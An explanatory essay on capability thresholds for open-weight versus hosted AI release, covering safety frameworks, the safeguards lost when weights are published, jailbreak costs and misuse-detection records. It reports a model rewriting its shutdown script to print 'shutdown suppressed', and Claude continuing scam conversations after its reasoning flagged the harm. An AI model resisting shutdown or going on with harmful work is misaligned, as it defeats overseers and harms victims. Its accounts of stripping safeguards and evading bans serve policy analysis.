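# Should open-weight release have a lower capability threshold than hosted deployment?

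## What do capability thresholds decide?

In AI safety policy, a capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has to treat a model differently. A company might decide in advance that a model able to give a beginner real help with a biological weapon needs extra protections before anyone outside the company uses it. Such a threshold can apply to offering a model as an online service or to publishing the model itself so that anyone can run a copy. People disagree about whether the threshold should be the same for both.

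An open-weight release puts a model's weights online for anyone to download. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes weights as the mathematical parameters that let a model process inputs and generate outputs. Training sets their values, and anyone who has them can run the model and change it. In hosted deployment, the developer keeps the weights, and users reach the model through a website or an API, an interface through which one program sends requests to another. A developer can switch off a hosted model. After an open-weight release, it can delete its own posting of the weights but cannot recall the copies other people have made.

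Many people call downloadable models "open source", though the term usually means more than publishing the weights. Most developers that publish weights keep back the training code and data, and some set conditions on use, as Meta does in its Llama licences. The difference matters little for thresholds, because the weights alone are enough to run and alter a model.

### The steps between hosting and publication

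Hosting a model and publishing its weights each cover only part of the range of release options. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorted these options into six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, API or cloud-based, downloadable, and fully open. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) uses this gradient and calls the choice between open and closed a "false dichotomy". It adds that even among downloadable models, the risks and benefits depend on which components the developer makes public. Three intermediate options come up repeatedly in the debate over thresholds.

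Hosted fine-tuning is the form of hosted access closest to handing over the weights. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a small set of chosen data, to change how it behaves. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) describes an early case in which OpenAI let customers fine-tune the model behind ChatGPT on their own data through its API. The customer can use the changed model but never receives its weights, so the developer can still inspect the training data and shut the changed model down.

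Vetted access limits a hosted model, or its less restricted version, to users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. Security work shows why a developer would want this. The skill that finds a software flaw so that someone can repair it also finds the flaw for an attacker, and for that reason, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company's generally available models block most cyber work. Professionals can apply to have some of the blocking lifted. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the guide for applicants, sets out three tiers:

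- Defense Access, for work such as malware analysis and incident response, is open to individuals who can show government identification.
- Red Team Access, for authorised attacks on an organisation's systems, takes organisations only and allows up to 75 approved users.
- Specialized Access covers offensive testing of systems such as power grids. It allows up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews each application in collaboration with the US government.

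Anthropic keeps records of most participants' use and can limit or withdraw anyone's access at any time. The protections on the same model therefore vary from person to person.

In a staged release, the developer gives more users access in steps. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong cyber abilities. That June, it announced access for about 150 more in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) and said that general access would have to wait for safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built. The same month, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 Sol to only about 20 approved customers at the US government's request and expected broader availability within weeks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026).

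In all three arrangements, the developer can still change its mind because it holds the only copies of the weights. Once it publishes them, it can't reverse that decision, however careful the earlier stages were.

### Frontier safety frameworks

Developers set their thresholds in documents with names such as frontier safety framework, frontier safety policy or responsible scaling policy. In these documents, a company states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The evaluation nonprofit METR introduced the idea in 2023, and one company piloted the first policy that September. Sixteen companies promised to write their own at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. By December 2025 twelve had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). California's SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework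 that describes the thresholds they use for catastrophic risk.

The frameworks concentrate on a few AI harms that could be very large and hard to reverse, and leave most others to other policies. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its survey *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) found a consensus forming around three areas.

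Chemical and biological weapons are the most widely shared concern, often grouped with radiological and nuclear weapons as CBRN. Eleven of the twelve policies in METR's list name them in some form. Companies fear that a model could supply expertise that only a few well-resourced groups have had until now. Cyberattacks, especially on critical infrastructure, come up almost as often. The third concern is loss of control, where an AI system might act against the intentions of the people running it or improve itself faster than they can oversee. Coverage varies most in this area. Some companies write about misalignment or autonomous replication, others about automated AI research, and METR's list shows only cyber, chemical and biological risks for Meta.

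These frameworks can change. Anthropic's February 2026 revision dropped cyber operations as a category, though the company still tests for them (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*). Constantin reported in August that OpenAI was revising its framework after a model came close to its critical cyber threshold (2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

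### Trigger and ceiling

The word "threshold" covers two different things in these documents, and much confusion about open weights comes from running them together.

One kind of threshold is a trigger, a level of capability at which safeguards become compulsory. The Frontier Model Forum calls this an "enabling capability threshold". For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" level for biology when it can meaningfully help a novice who is trying to create a known biological or chemical threat. A developer can still release a model that reaches a trigger. In 2025, several companies could not rule out that their new models would help novices in this way, and they released the models with additional safeguards.

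The other is a ceiling, above which the developer may not release the model at all. The Forum describes "acceptable training or deployment thresholds", which determine whether a model that has passed a trigger is safe enough to deploy once its safeguards are in place. METR's tables show that a policy can have one without the other. Nine of the twelve policies contain capability thresholds and nine contain conditions for halting deployment, but Magic's has only the thresholds and Naver's has only the halting conditions.

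Developers generally define a trigger by what the model can do and a ceiling by how much risk remains after safeguards. A developer first assesses the risk without safeguards by testing the model's capabilities. It then adds safeguards, often has testers try to break them, and judges the remaining risk. Bengio and colleagues describe this sequence as common across the frameworks. They also note that the frameworks typically lack explicit numerical limits on risk, and that there is no established way to check a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable. A ceiling is therefore usually a judgement that safeguards are sufficient, and outsiders can seldom tell exactly where it lies.

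Residual risk depends on both the model and how it is released. A filter on the developer's servers lowers this risk for the hosted version but not for a downloaded copy. Under its framework, Meta assesses a model's risk in the proposed setting, which may be closed deployment, limited release or open weights.

### One trigger, two ceilings

Suppose a developer scores its models for dangerous capability on a scale from 0 to 100, measures risk as expected harm per year in arbitrary units, and accepts at most 16 units. Without safeguards, a model that scores 50 carries 16 units of risk, and every 10 points above that doubles the risk. The developer therefore sets its trigger at 50, because any stronger model would exceed the limit without safeguards.

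The developer has two kinds of safeguard. Safeguards built into the weights, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, halve the risk, and we assume for now that they survive publication. Safeguards on the developer's servers, such as filters and account bans, remove three-quarters of the remaining risk. Checking users' identities halves what is left.

| Capability score | Risk before safeguards | Residual risk, open-weight release | Residual risk, hosted for the public | Residual risk, vetted access |
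|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| 60 | 32 | 16 | 4 | 2 |
| 70 | 64 | 32 | 8 | 4 |
| 80 | 128 | 64 | 16 | 8 |
| 90 | 256 | 128 | 32 | 16 |

The developer uses the same trigger and the same risk limit of 16 throughout, but models reach that limit at a different score in each column. The developer can publish the weights of a model that scores up to 60, host one that scores up to 80 for the general public, and offer one that scores up to 90 to vetted users. If *k* is the share of risk that remains after safeguards, the ceiling is 50 + 10 × log₂(1/*k*). For open release *k* is one half, and for public hosting it is one eighth. Open release therefore leaves four times as much risk, which is two doublings and lowers the ceiling by 20 points. If users can strip out the built-in safeguards after downloading the model, *k* for open release rises to 1 and its ceiling drops to 50. Because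 50 is also the trigger, the developer could then not publish any model dangerous enough to need safeguards.

Anterola and colleagues use a more careful version of the same reasoning. For each route to harm, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the probability that an attempt succeeds and the harm it would do if it did. They subtract the harm that would have happened without AI, add up the routes, and multiply the total by an "exposure scalar" for the type of release. The scalar is 1 for public API access and less than 1 for gated access. It can be more than 1 for open weights, because people can copy the model, fine-tune it, remove its safety layers and build it into autonomous tools. The invented developer's scalar is 4 for open release and one half for vetted access. Real values are much harder to obtain. The paper's own figures are illustrative assumptions, and Anterola and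 colleagues consider their evidence weakest on how much the conditions of release change the harm.

### The question

The hosted threshold is the highest capability at which a developer may host a model with its safeguards in place. The open-release threshold is the highest capability at which a developer may publish the model's weights. The question is whether the open-release threshold should be lower, and if so by how much.

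A lower threshold is stricter because it also stops less capable models. Suppose a developer sets the threshold at 60 for open release and 80 for hosting. The dispute is about the models in between, such as one that scores 70, which the developer may host but not publish. Some developers already decide the two cases separately. DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose main models are downloadable, announced in December 2026 that approval for hosted service would not automatically extend to the weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

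A developer can set a lower capability threshold for open release without tolerating less risk. The invented developer accepts 16 units of risk for either kind of release, and its two ceilings differ only because its safeguards can do different things in each setting. Someone who wants "the same standard" for open and hosted models may therefore mean the same limit on residual risk, which allows two capability thresholds, or the same capability threshold, which allows more residual risk for open weights. Only the second conflicts with a lower threshold for open release. People who favor a single capability threshold can argue that hosted safeguards remove little risk in practice, so the two ceilings would be closer together. They can also point to factors the example leaves out, such as the benefits of open weights or the possibility that an equally capable model is already available for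 download.

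## Which protections are lost when weights are public?

The invented developer could host a stronger model than it could publish because some of its safeguards ran on its own servers. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, write that a real developer can monitor a hosted model's use, set rate limits, revoke access, update the safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. The developer can do none of this to a downloaded copy. Trained refusals are part of the weights, so they are copied with them.

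| Protection | What it does on a hosted model | Who operates it | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The model declines dangerous requests | Nobody, once training is over | Survive, but users can remove them |
| Input and output filters | Separate software blocks dangerous requests and answers | The developer | Disappear, unless whoever runs the copy adds new ones |
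| Usage monitoring | Software and staff look for patterns of misuse | The developer | Disappears |
| Rate limits | Cap how much each account can use the model | The developer | Disappear; only the user's hardware limits use |
| Identity checks | Tie an account to a known person or organisation | The developer, sometimes with a government | Disappear |
| Account bans | Cut off a user who breaks the rules | The developer | Disappear |
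| Later patches | Fix a weakness for all users at once | The developer | Survive in part: users can keep the old version |
| Withdrawal | Ends all access to the model | The developer, sometimes under government orders | Disappears for every existing copy |

### Trained refusals

A language model gets most of its knowledge of chemistry or software from its initial training on a huge body of text. The developer then trains it further on examples of good behaviour, including refusals of dangerous requests. Both stages adjust the same weights, so someone who downloads them gets the refusals along with the knowledge. If they run the model unchanged, it will still decline much of what the developer taught it to decline.

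Users can remove refusals for the same reason. Training a model to refuse changes when it will use its knowledge, but mostly leaves the knowledge in place. Anyone who holds the weights can continue the training and push the model back towards answering. This costs little, since only the model's behaviour has to change. (A developer could also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights from the start, which would leave less for a user to uncover.)

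Toh and Jain review several experiments in which further training weakened a model's safeguards. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a 2023 Meta model, with less than $200 of computing. Qi and colleagues found that even harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals, so a company that adapts an open model to its own business may weaken them by accident. Undoing the safety training of a much stronger recent model is still inexpensive. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, puts the price at about $1,200 for GLM-5.3, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

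Hosted models can also lose their protections, as Zhan and colleagues showed by fine-tuning a closed model through its API. The provider can detect such an attempt and shut off the altered model, but no one can do this when the model runs on a user's own computer.

Attackers may not need to retrain an open model to get past its safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. Anthropic, which published the paper, makes Claude and competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, so it has an interest in the comparison.

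### SaferAI's test of GLM-5.2

How often a downloaded model refuses also depends on how much its developer trained it to. In 2026, SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, compared GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, with closed models on tasks in offensive cyber work and dual-use biology, which can serve both medicine and weapons. GLM-5.2 trailed two leading closed models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, by a few months in ability, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

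The models differed far more in what they refused. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark on it. The incomplete result also weakens the capability comparison.

Z.ai probably trained GLM-5.2 to decline very little in these areas, which would explain its refusal rate of zero. Publishing the weights can't explain it, since publication doesn't remove the refusals a model was trained to make. SaferAI's result therefore partly reflects one developer's choices, and another open-weight model could refuse more of the same tasks.

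CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reached a somewhat milder verdict on the same model, GLM-5.2, in July 2026. It found that the model's safeguards allowed help with developing cyber exploits and blocked some sensitive biology questions, though fewer than the American comparison models did. GLM-5.2 also seemed harder to jailbreak (to prompt into answering what it would normally refuse) than other Chinese open-weight models. CAISI added that people who host an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, regardless of how well the safeguards resist jailbreaks.

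Z.ai can make up for weak refusals on its hosted service by putting filters around the model, but it can't filter the downloaded copies. If a developer relies on filters and trains few refusals into the model, the hosted version will therefore be much better protected against misuse than the downloaded one.

### Filters

A filter is a separate program, often a small AI model, that checks a user's request before the main model answers, or the answer before the user sees it. It can catch a dangerous answer even after someone has bypassed the main model's refusals. Because the filter isn't part of the weights, a downloaded model comes without it.

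Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) provides the most direct measurement of the difference. Concordia, a safety consultancy in Beijing, tested the open-weight model that DeepSeek had released on August 13, both with and without additional guardrails. DeepSeek commissioned the work, but they agreed the fee in advance and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. The report covers 36 evaluations: 16 of capabilities, 13 of behaviour and 7 of resistance to attack, according to Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026).

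To test whether DeepSeek's V4 Pro would let itself be switched off, Concordia gave it a task in an environment with a script that would shut it down once the task was done. The model rewrote the script in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. Faisal (2026) reports in *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* that in one case the model changed the script to print "shutdown suppressed" and went on working.

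There are good reasons not to rely heavily on these two percentages. In 80% of the unguarded runs, the model showed signs of knowing it was being tested, and Concordia AI itself advises care in interpreting the results. Its public summary doesn't give the number of cases. The results also concern resistance to shutdown, while most of the argument about open weights is about models helping criminals.

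The jailbreak tests are more directly relevant to that argument. Concordia used adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to the model's responses. These lowered the model's safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the type of risk. Guardrails improved its robustness by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. This reversed a substantial part of the loss, but someone attacking a downloaded copy can run it without the guardrails.

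Even so, Concordia's figures probably understate what a developer gives up by publishing the weights. Concordia ran black-box tests, sending prompts through an API and reading the answers, so its unguarded results describe the model as DeepSeek trained it. A user with the weights could retrain the model to refuse less. The guarded results also don't measure how much protection a developer can add by watching an account for weeks and then closing it.

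People who run open models can add their own filters. Mistral, a French developer, has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*, published by eWeek, points out that an organisation running GLM-5.2 must also supply its own access controls, logging and monitoring. A bank may well do all this to control how its staff and customers use the model, but someone who downloads the model to misuse it has no reason to. DeepSeek now plans to test its models without server-side filters before publishing their weights, according to ChinaTechNews.

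### Monitoring, rate limits and accounts

Monitoring, rate limits, identity checks and account bans all depend on users sending their requests through the developer's servers. A developer can learn little from a single question about a software flaw, because a defender and an attacker would word it the same way. If one account asks hundreds of questions about one hospital's systems, the developer has much more reason to suspect an attack, and can investigate the account, ban it and warn the hospital. Rate limits slow down anyone who needs thousands of attempts.

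When someone runs a downloaded model, the developer doesn't see the requests and has no account to ban. It also doesn't find out how people are misusing the model, which it would want to know before releasing the next one. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, concludes that developers of open-weight models must work out before release who might attack and with what skills, money and time. The developer of a hosted model should do the same, but it can correct a wrong guess after release.

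Once a model's weights are public, its developer can no longer check the identity of everyone who gets it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai spent two weeks evaluating GLM-5.3's safety with vetted security partners and then published the weights. Anyone could then get the model without telling Z.ai who they were. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws.

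### Patches and withdrawal

Hosted models have weaknesses too. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of dangerous request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Next Web notes that a company can patch a closed model after such a finding but can't recall open weights. The developer of a hosted model can therefore keep trying to improve its safeguards, though how much risk they remove in practice is a separate question.

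The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, as DeepSeek has done. Concordia found the August version of V4 Pro substantially safer than the April one. Users who want a safer model will update, but people who have the April version can keep using it, and those who were exploiting its weakness have every reason to. Vultr's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*, a page in a cloud company's list of models, describes the August model as superseding the earlier preview, but the list still has a separate entry for "DeepSeek V4 Pro".

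Withdrawing a model altogether is the most drastic step a developer can take. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that in June 2026 the US government restricted access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5. Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 a day later. Tech Times' *AI Export Controls Fail Their First Real Test* (2026) observed that no export order could reach a model anyone in the world could download.

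GLM-5.2 was also a fairly strong model. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier.

### What control remains

After release, some control passes to other people, and the developer keeps a weaker form of control through its licence. A licence can forbid certain uses, but many don't. DeepSeek mainly uses the MIT licence, as does Z.ai for GLM-5.3, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model if they keep the copyright notice. A stricter licence gives the developer grounds to sue, but the developer must first discover the breach and find the person responsible, without the monitoring and user accounts that would have helped with both. A lawsuit also comes after the harm, and the threat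 of one is unlikely to deter someone already risking prison by planning to attack a hospital.

Model-hosting sites such as Hugging Face can remove a model from public view. *AI backdoors meet their match as agents read inside models* (Linford, 2026) links to a November 2026 report that Hugging Face had disabled five models that hid malware. That was a fairly easy decision, because hidden malware harms the people who download the model. The decision is harder for a model that works as its developer intended but could also help an attacker.

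After a site removes a model, people who already have copies can post them elsewhere, sometimes altered. Public repositories hold millions of models, and Toh and Jain note that a substantial share are variants of relatively few original releases. Each time someone alters and re-uploads a model, it becomes harder to tell where that version came from and who is responsible for it.

Once weights are public, cloud companies come closest to taking over the developer's role in preventing misuse. Many users would rather pay a company to run a large model than run it themselves, and both NVIDIA and Vultr offer DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813. A company that serves the model can filter requests, watch for misuse and ban customers. Vultr, for example, has its own terms of service and acceptable use policy. But each company decides how strict to be, and DeepSeek can't make any of them use its filters. A customer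 banned by one can go to another, perhaps in a different country. Customers can also rent bare machines and load the model themselves, in which case the cloud company has a record of who rented the hardware but not necessarily of what they asked the model.

The cost of hardware keeps some people from running the largest models. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, which take up 800 gigabytes even at half a byte each, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. Bernstein's *DeepSeek V4 (Flash + Pro)*, a guide to self-hosting these models, specifies several GPUs (the specialised chips that run AI models) for V4 Pro, but only one data-centre GPU for the smaller V4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters.

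The cost of hardware is a weaker barrier than a developer's rate limit because it depends on users' money rather than their conduct. It stops a student with a laptop but not a well-funded criminal group, and anyone who can't afford the machines can rent them by the hour. Using an open model through someone else's service can be cheaper still. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 rivalled Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in agentic work and cost roughly half as much to run.

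## How much risk do hosted safeguards remove?

Losing the developer's filters, monitoring and account controls matters only to the extent that they work. The hypothetical developer's server-side safeguards removed three-quarters of the risk that remained after training, which let it host a model 20 points more capable than the most capable one it could publish. If they had removed only half, the gap would have been 10 points. If they had removed nothing, hosting and publishing would have carried nearly the same risk of misuse, so the gap would have shrunk further and the case for two thresholds would have been weaker.

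No one has established how much risk hosted safeguards remove for any real model. Most of the evidence comes from experts who try to defeat the safeguards and from developers' reports of misuse they caught.

### How hard are the safeguards to defeat?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models by posing as an attacker. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. AISI's experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model and more than seven hours in the later one. AISI attributes the increase to extra layers of protection, such as real-time monitoring, and to companies' efforts to find and fix jailbreaks quickly. It expects a novice to take far longer than its experts.

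The experts still succeeded both times. At the time of the report, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, and the answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. The better safeguards delayed a skilled attacker by most of a working day but didn't much reduce what the attacker got.

Biology is also one of the best-defended topics. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on AISI's work, Davies (2025) gave jailbreak times of five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. He estimated that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. AISI could break some less protected hosted models about as quickly as open-weight ones, so the gap depends on how well the closed model is defended. AISI also found almost no correlation between a model's capability and its resistance to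 attack, so developers can't expect a stronger model to be safer unless they also spend more on protecting it.

For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand automated prompts against four hosted models. It estimated how much an attacker with the same tools would have to spend to find a jailbreak that worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. For xAI's Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to cover every domain tested, and $24 was enough for cyber alone. Jailbreaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

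These prices are for an attacker who makes little effort. FAR.AI held some attacks back and found that expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks for some models by about ten. Human experts may therefore defeat a model that held up in these tests. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, the predecessor of GPT-5.6, that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for their evaluation.

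OpenAI strengthened its filters for GPT-5.6, then worked on the trained refusals of its successor, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reports that on its own cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refuses 59%. Hosting also helps protect trained refusals, because users can't freely retrain a hosted model.

Anthropic has measured how much cyber ability its filters leave to users. Claude Mythos 5 scored far ahead of the older Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks such as exploit development. Fable 5, the Mythos-class model that Anthropic offers to the general public, scored about the same as Opus 4.8 because its filters detect cyber requests and send them to the older model. For someone who can't get past the filters, Fable 5 is about as useful in a cyberattack as Opus 4.8, whereas publishing a Mythos-class model's weights would give everyone its full ability. This comparison depends on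 the filters working, and soon after Fable 5's launch, Anthropic disputed a claim that someone had jailbroken it, according to SecurityWeek.

### What do developers catch?

A developer can still notice misuse that its filters let through. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They left out banned accounts with too little detail to classify. They scored each account's risk by the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm. The share at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. Misuse probably became more serious, though Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

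OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company disrupted more than 40 networks, each of which may run many accounts, between February 2024 and October 2025. It concludes that attackers were using AI to speed up familiar methods without gaining new offensive abilities. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, is much less reassuring. It reports that lone operators now run campaigns that would have required a skilled team a year earlier.

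Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or Mythos models in that period, apart from one case of illicit distillation (training another model on a model's answers without permission). This is encouraging because those models have its strongest safeguards. But Fable 5 only launched in June 2026 and was suspended for part of the summer, and Anthropic can only report misuse it detected.

### Bans and identity checks

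A person whose account is banned can often open another. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was developing the platform on ordinary subscriptions under new identities.

Large organisations can prepare for account bans. Anthropic says that operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers as training data. When Anthropic banned them, it says, the operators continued with a second pool of accounts. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026.

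Identity checks should make it harder for banned users to open new accounts. Anthropic can require a check when it sees signs of abuse, such as resale of access or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. But a check only confirms who opened an account, and someone else may be using it. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole one company's API key, the credential that lets the company's software use a model, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The account belonged to a legitimate customer, so an identity check would not have helped.

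Stricter vetting may work better. All the distillation campaigns that Anthropic detected from Chinese labs targeted its generally available models, and it saw no attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which only approved users can reach. But vetting also burdens honest users. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers have to weigh identity verification against privacy, and that detailed monitoring may be unsuitable for people who work with classified information.

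### Novices, criminals and states

How well safeguards work depends on the attacker. Anthropic designed its biology filter mainly to stop novices from getting help with known weapons. A novice is likely to ask for dangerous information openly and has little idea how to proceed after a refusal.

The filter does much less against a trained scientist whose work could serve either medicine or weapons. Anthropic describes two researchers in state-supported programmes who used Claude to study venoms and toxins, largely without interference from the filter. Anthropic doesn't claim that either meant harm. Blocking their requests would also have blocked drug research. Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users.

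Even when filters don't stop an expert's work, they can leave the expert with a much less capable assistant. Another researcher spent several weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals and exchanged thousands of messages with Claude. The filters on Anthropic's stronger models block this kind of work, so the researcher did all of it on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of the company's weakest models. Anthropic estimates that most of the help was clerical.

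State-backed hackers have the time and money to keep looking for ways around hosted safeguards. Anthropic traced one operation to a Russian-speaking group whose methods matched those of Russian state espionage. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and used AI at every stage. Anthropic eventually disrupted the group's use of Claude, but by then the group had stolen hundreds of gigabytes of data.

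These differences make it hard to describe a safeguard's effectiveness with one number. Suppose 1,000 attackers a year try to misuse a hosted model, and all would succeed without safeguards. The figures are invented, and harm is in arbitrary units.

| Attacker | Attempts | Share stopped | Harm per success | Harm without safeguards | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 900 | 90% | 1 | 900 | 810 |
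| Criminal groups | 90 | 50% | 10 | 900 | 450 |
| State-backed groups | 10 | 10% | 200 | 2,000 | 200 |
| All | 1,000 | 86% | – | 3,800 | 1,460 |

The safeguards stop 86% of attempts but prevent only 38% of the harm, because the few attackers who get through do the most damage. But state-backed groups could do much of that damage without the model. If they would have caused 90% of their harm anyway, the model adds only 200 units of harm through them, of which the safeguards prevent 20. Across all attackers, the model then adds 2,000 units, of which the safeguards prevent 1,280, or 64%. A developer and a critic could therefore agree about every attacker in the table and still disagree about how well the safeguards work, because they use different percentages.

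### What does detection add?

Detecting an instance of misuse is useful even when it is too late to prevent it. Anthropic discovered the platform for life scientists because a filter had blocked one grant application, which proposed gain-of-function research on the chikungunya virus. Gain-of-function research alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties. Investigators followed up on the blocked request and found the network behind it. Anthropic then told other AI companies and government authorities.

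Hosts also receive information from other companies. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), OpenAI began investigating a scam operation in Cambodia after a tip from WhatsApp, and later passed on further signs of the operation to other companies and the authorities. OpenAI could act on the tip because it had accounts to examine.

Users sometimes reveal more than their misuse of the model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user who wrote about tactics for targeting people in China. OpenAI searched public sources and found activity that matched some of those tactics, aimed at dissidents and critics around the world. Anthropic argues that AI companies now see threats that governments can't. Its report is meant to advance that argument, but the cases support it.

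Developers also use what they learn to improve their safeguards. After the study of 832 accounts, Anthropic updated its filters to catch the behaviour it had found among the most dangerous users. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk, according to the model's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release.

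All of this requires the host to keep records. Some services promise not to retain any customer data, and the life scientists' platform used one of them to hide its users' questions. Anthropic considers at least some data retention necessary for safe access to advanced biological abilities.

### Are hosted safeguards too weak to justify a different threshold?

People who favour a single threshold can use much of this evidence to argue that hosting offers little protection. FAR.AI needed only $58 to find a jailbreak that worked across every domain on Grok 4.5, far less than Vonk's figure of about $1,200 for undoing the safety training of the open-weight GLM-5.3. If a hosted model is cheaper to misuse than an open one, it seems odd to allow hosted deployment but forbid open-weight release.

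Developers also tend to catch misuse after it has done harm. Of the 832 banned accounts, 560 had used Claude to help develop malware. In April 2026, a Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles and chat with at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, and Claude continued even in some exchanges where its reasoning had identified the harm.

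Attackers who meet strong safeguards can also switch to another model. The life scientists' platform sent the requests that Claude would refuse to a competitor's model. Fable's safeguards led Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) to give up trying to extract the model's cyber abilities, and it switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model. The safeguards protected Fable, but they may have reduced overall risk much less. FAR.AI likewise says of its four models that security depends heavily on the weakest one an attacker can reach.

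The price comparison weakens the case for hosted safeguards less than it seems to. A jailbreak of Grok 4.5 works only until xAI fixes it, and anyone who uses it does so on xAI's servers, where the company can notice. Someone who pays $1,200 to retrain an open model has a permanently altered copy and can share it for free. FAR.AI also reports that every weakness it found is of a known type that other developers already defend against. The cheap jailbreaks are therefore evidence that two companies had failed to put these defences in place by July 2026, which both can still do.

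Safeguards can also reduce risk without stopping every attacker. If an attack takes seven hours of expert work instead of 10 minutes, fewer people will manage it. If a scam network loses its accounts every few weeks, it reaches fewer victims. AISI argues that strong protection on the most capable models can delay a dangerous ability becoming cheap and widely available, giving defenders an "adaptation buffer" in which to prepare. This delay helps more against software attacks, where defenders can use the time to repair flaws, than against threats for which nobody knows how to build a defence.

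The objection is strongest against developers whose hosted safeguards are poor, but it doesn't give them a reason to publish more capable models. If the hypothetical developer's server-side safeguards turned out to be worthless, it would have to lower its ceiling for public hosting from 80 to 60, the same as its unchanged ceiling for open release.

### What nobody has measured

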